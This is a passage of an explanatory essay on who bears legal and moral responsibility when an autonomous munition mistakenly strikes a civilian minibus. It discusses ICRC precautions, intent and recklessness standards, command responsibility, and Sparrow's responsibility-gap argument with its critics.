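Urgency is a better excuse when the commander has no alternative. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the battery also had a missile with a camera and an operator who could steer it away from a minibus, the commander may have been obliged to use that instead. The ICRC would also judge most of the other cases more strictly. It considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and a commander who knows the target area is a town knows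 that civilians drive there.

American policy can be stricter than the law of war. The U.S. Department of Defense ties a weapon's use to its testing, so launching a desert-tested munition into a town could break the department's rules even if an emergency made the launch lawful.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A commander can break the law of war without committing a war crime, because criminal responsibility depends largely on the commander's state of mind. A commander who wants to hit civilians acts with intent. One who knows there is a serious chance of hitting them, and accepts it, is reckless. One who fails to notice a risk that a reasonable commander would have noticed is negligent.

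In the Galić case, the ICTY held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one but not a merely negligent one. The line between the two is slightly unclear, because the judgment requires proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, and "should have been aware" closely resembles a negligence standard. The tribunal's summary uses only "was aware". The choice of wording could decide a case about a careless commander.

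The International Criminal Court (ICC) applies a narrower test. A person commits the crime of attacking civilians only if they intended civilians to be the object of the attack, according to the elements listed by the Case Matrix Network, a legal research service. The court's statute generally requires that a person meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Many lawyers think this excludes recklessness.

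Suppose the commander had received the correct figure for the town, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and took it to mean a 5 per cent chance that the attack would hit a civilian vehicle. The real chance was 87 per cent. Many doctors make similar mistakes with medical tests. The commander knew there was some risk, but honestly believed it was about one-seventeenth of its true size. A 5 per cent risk might have been defensible if the target was a missile launcher about to fire. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander knew the risk was much higher, or had deliberately avoided finding out.

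Article 32 of the ICC's statute allows a mistake of fact as a defence if the accused therefore lacked the required state of mind. Hayashi thinks the court should accept only reasonable mistakes, so that commanders can't avoid liability by deliberately ignoring the facts. That would help, but someone must still decide which mistakes are reasonable. The Department of Defense says the standard of care depends on the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession. If poor training leads most officers to misread false-alarm rates, that mistake may look normal, which could lower the standard for the whole profession.

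The criminal rules also discourage commanders from asking for the true figure, because one who learns it and launches anyway is easier to convict than one who never asks. Military rules can correct this by punishing carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In a 2020 statement to the UN experts, the United States said that doctrine and procedures set standards for which commanders can be held accountable under domestic law. An army could forbid launches into any type of terrain that the trials did not cover. A military court would then have to establish that the commander knew the rule and where the trials took place, but not what the commander understood about probability.

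### Who may have to answer for a wrongful strike

The operator who launched the munition may bear the least responsibility. An operator who set the boundaries correctly and had no reason to doubt the order probably did nothing wrong, but one who secretly widened the search area or obeyed a plainly criminal order could be guilty of a crime.

The commander who ordered the launch is the most obvious person to investigate, because that officer chose the weapon, the place and the time. Any charge would depend on the commander's state of mind.

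Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be liable for failing to control subordinates. A prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know that they were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible. The judges convicted Galić for his own part in the campaign. They also found that he knew about his troops' crimes and neither prevented nor punished them, according to extracts in the Global Health and Human Rights Database.

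This doctrine works poorly for autonomous weapons. It requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit crimes. If the commander who launched it made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the general to prevent or punish. The general would be more likely to be held liable after a second or third strike on a minibus, because the reports would give the general reason to suspect that battery commanders were now accepting the risk knowingly.

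The officials who approved fielding the weapon are further from the strike, and would be difficult to convict of a war crime unless they knew that troops would use it unlawfully. The Department of Defense says people who do wrong during development or testing could be held accountable, at least under domestic law. An engineer who falsified the report is the clearest case. An under secretary who read an honest report and misjudged it is more likely to be questioned by Congress than prosecuted.

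A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But someone still has to show that those forces broke the law, and the department says that accidents and equipment malfunctions are not violations, even if they kill civilians. A state can also pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed aboard an airliner that USS *Vincennes* had shot down.

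Whether the munition in the town malfunctioned is debatable, because it did what its designers built it to do, but did it badly there. Calling the error a malfunction makes it sound like bad luck, although one phone call could have prevented it.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody may be fairly responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The argument runs as follows:

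1. A war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its designers, the commander who ordered its use and the machine.
3. Blaming the designers is unfair if they warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The more it learns and chooses for itself, the less they control it, much as parents do not control their grown children.
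4. Blaming the commander is unfair because the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
5. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer, so nobody can really punish it.
6. Nobody can therefore be fairly held responsible, and using such a weapon is unethical.

Sparrow had in mind a machine more independent than a munition that matches radar signals to a library. The fourth premise fits that munition badly, because its commander decides what it may attack, where and for how long.

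One reply accepts that the commander did not choose the minibus, but holds the commander responsible for the risk, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible even though they did not choose which child it bites. The ICRC similarly insists that a human always makes the decision to launch. The reply is convincing if the commander knew, or could have found out, how dangerous the weapon was, but much less so if the weapon's behaviour was impossible to predict, which was Sparrow's point.

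The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Victims' families would then know who was responsible, and the person might be more careful before signing. But accepting responsibility does not give the person control over the weapon, and punishing someone for harm that no amount of care could have prevented looks like scapegoating.

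Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, also philosophers, dispute the first premise. Engineers build bridges to an accepted level of risk, and if one fails despite good work within that limit, there may be no one to blame. They argue that governments could set similar limits for autonomous weapons, and would be responsible for choosing them well. This seems right about some accidents, since people already die in war without anyone being at fault. But the people who accept a bridge's risk mostly get to use the bridge, while the people in the minibus had no say in the limit and got nothing in return.

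Governments have not settled whether autonomy could create an accountability gap, and the UN expert group recorded "divergent views" on the question (United Nations, 2019). The United States argues that autonomous weapons could improve accountability, because they can automatically record what they did and flag unusual uses for review. These records would help investigators establish why the munition attacked the minibus, but investigators would also need to know what the commander had read and asked.

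With current weapons, the more likely gap comes from how armies divide knowledge. A tester may know that every trial took place in the desert, a staff officer may leave that out of a one-page briefing, and the commander may know that the target area is a town. Each of them could be a little careless without being reckless. Prosecutors might then have nobody to charge with a war crime, even though the army as a whole had the information to avoid killing nine people.
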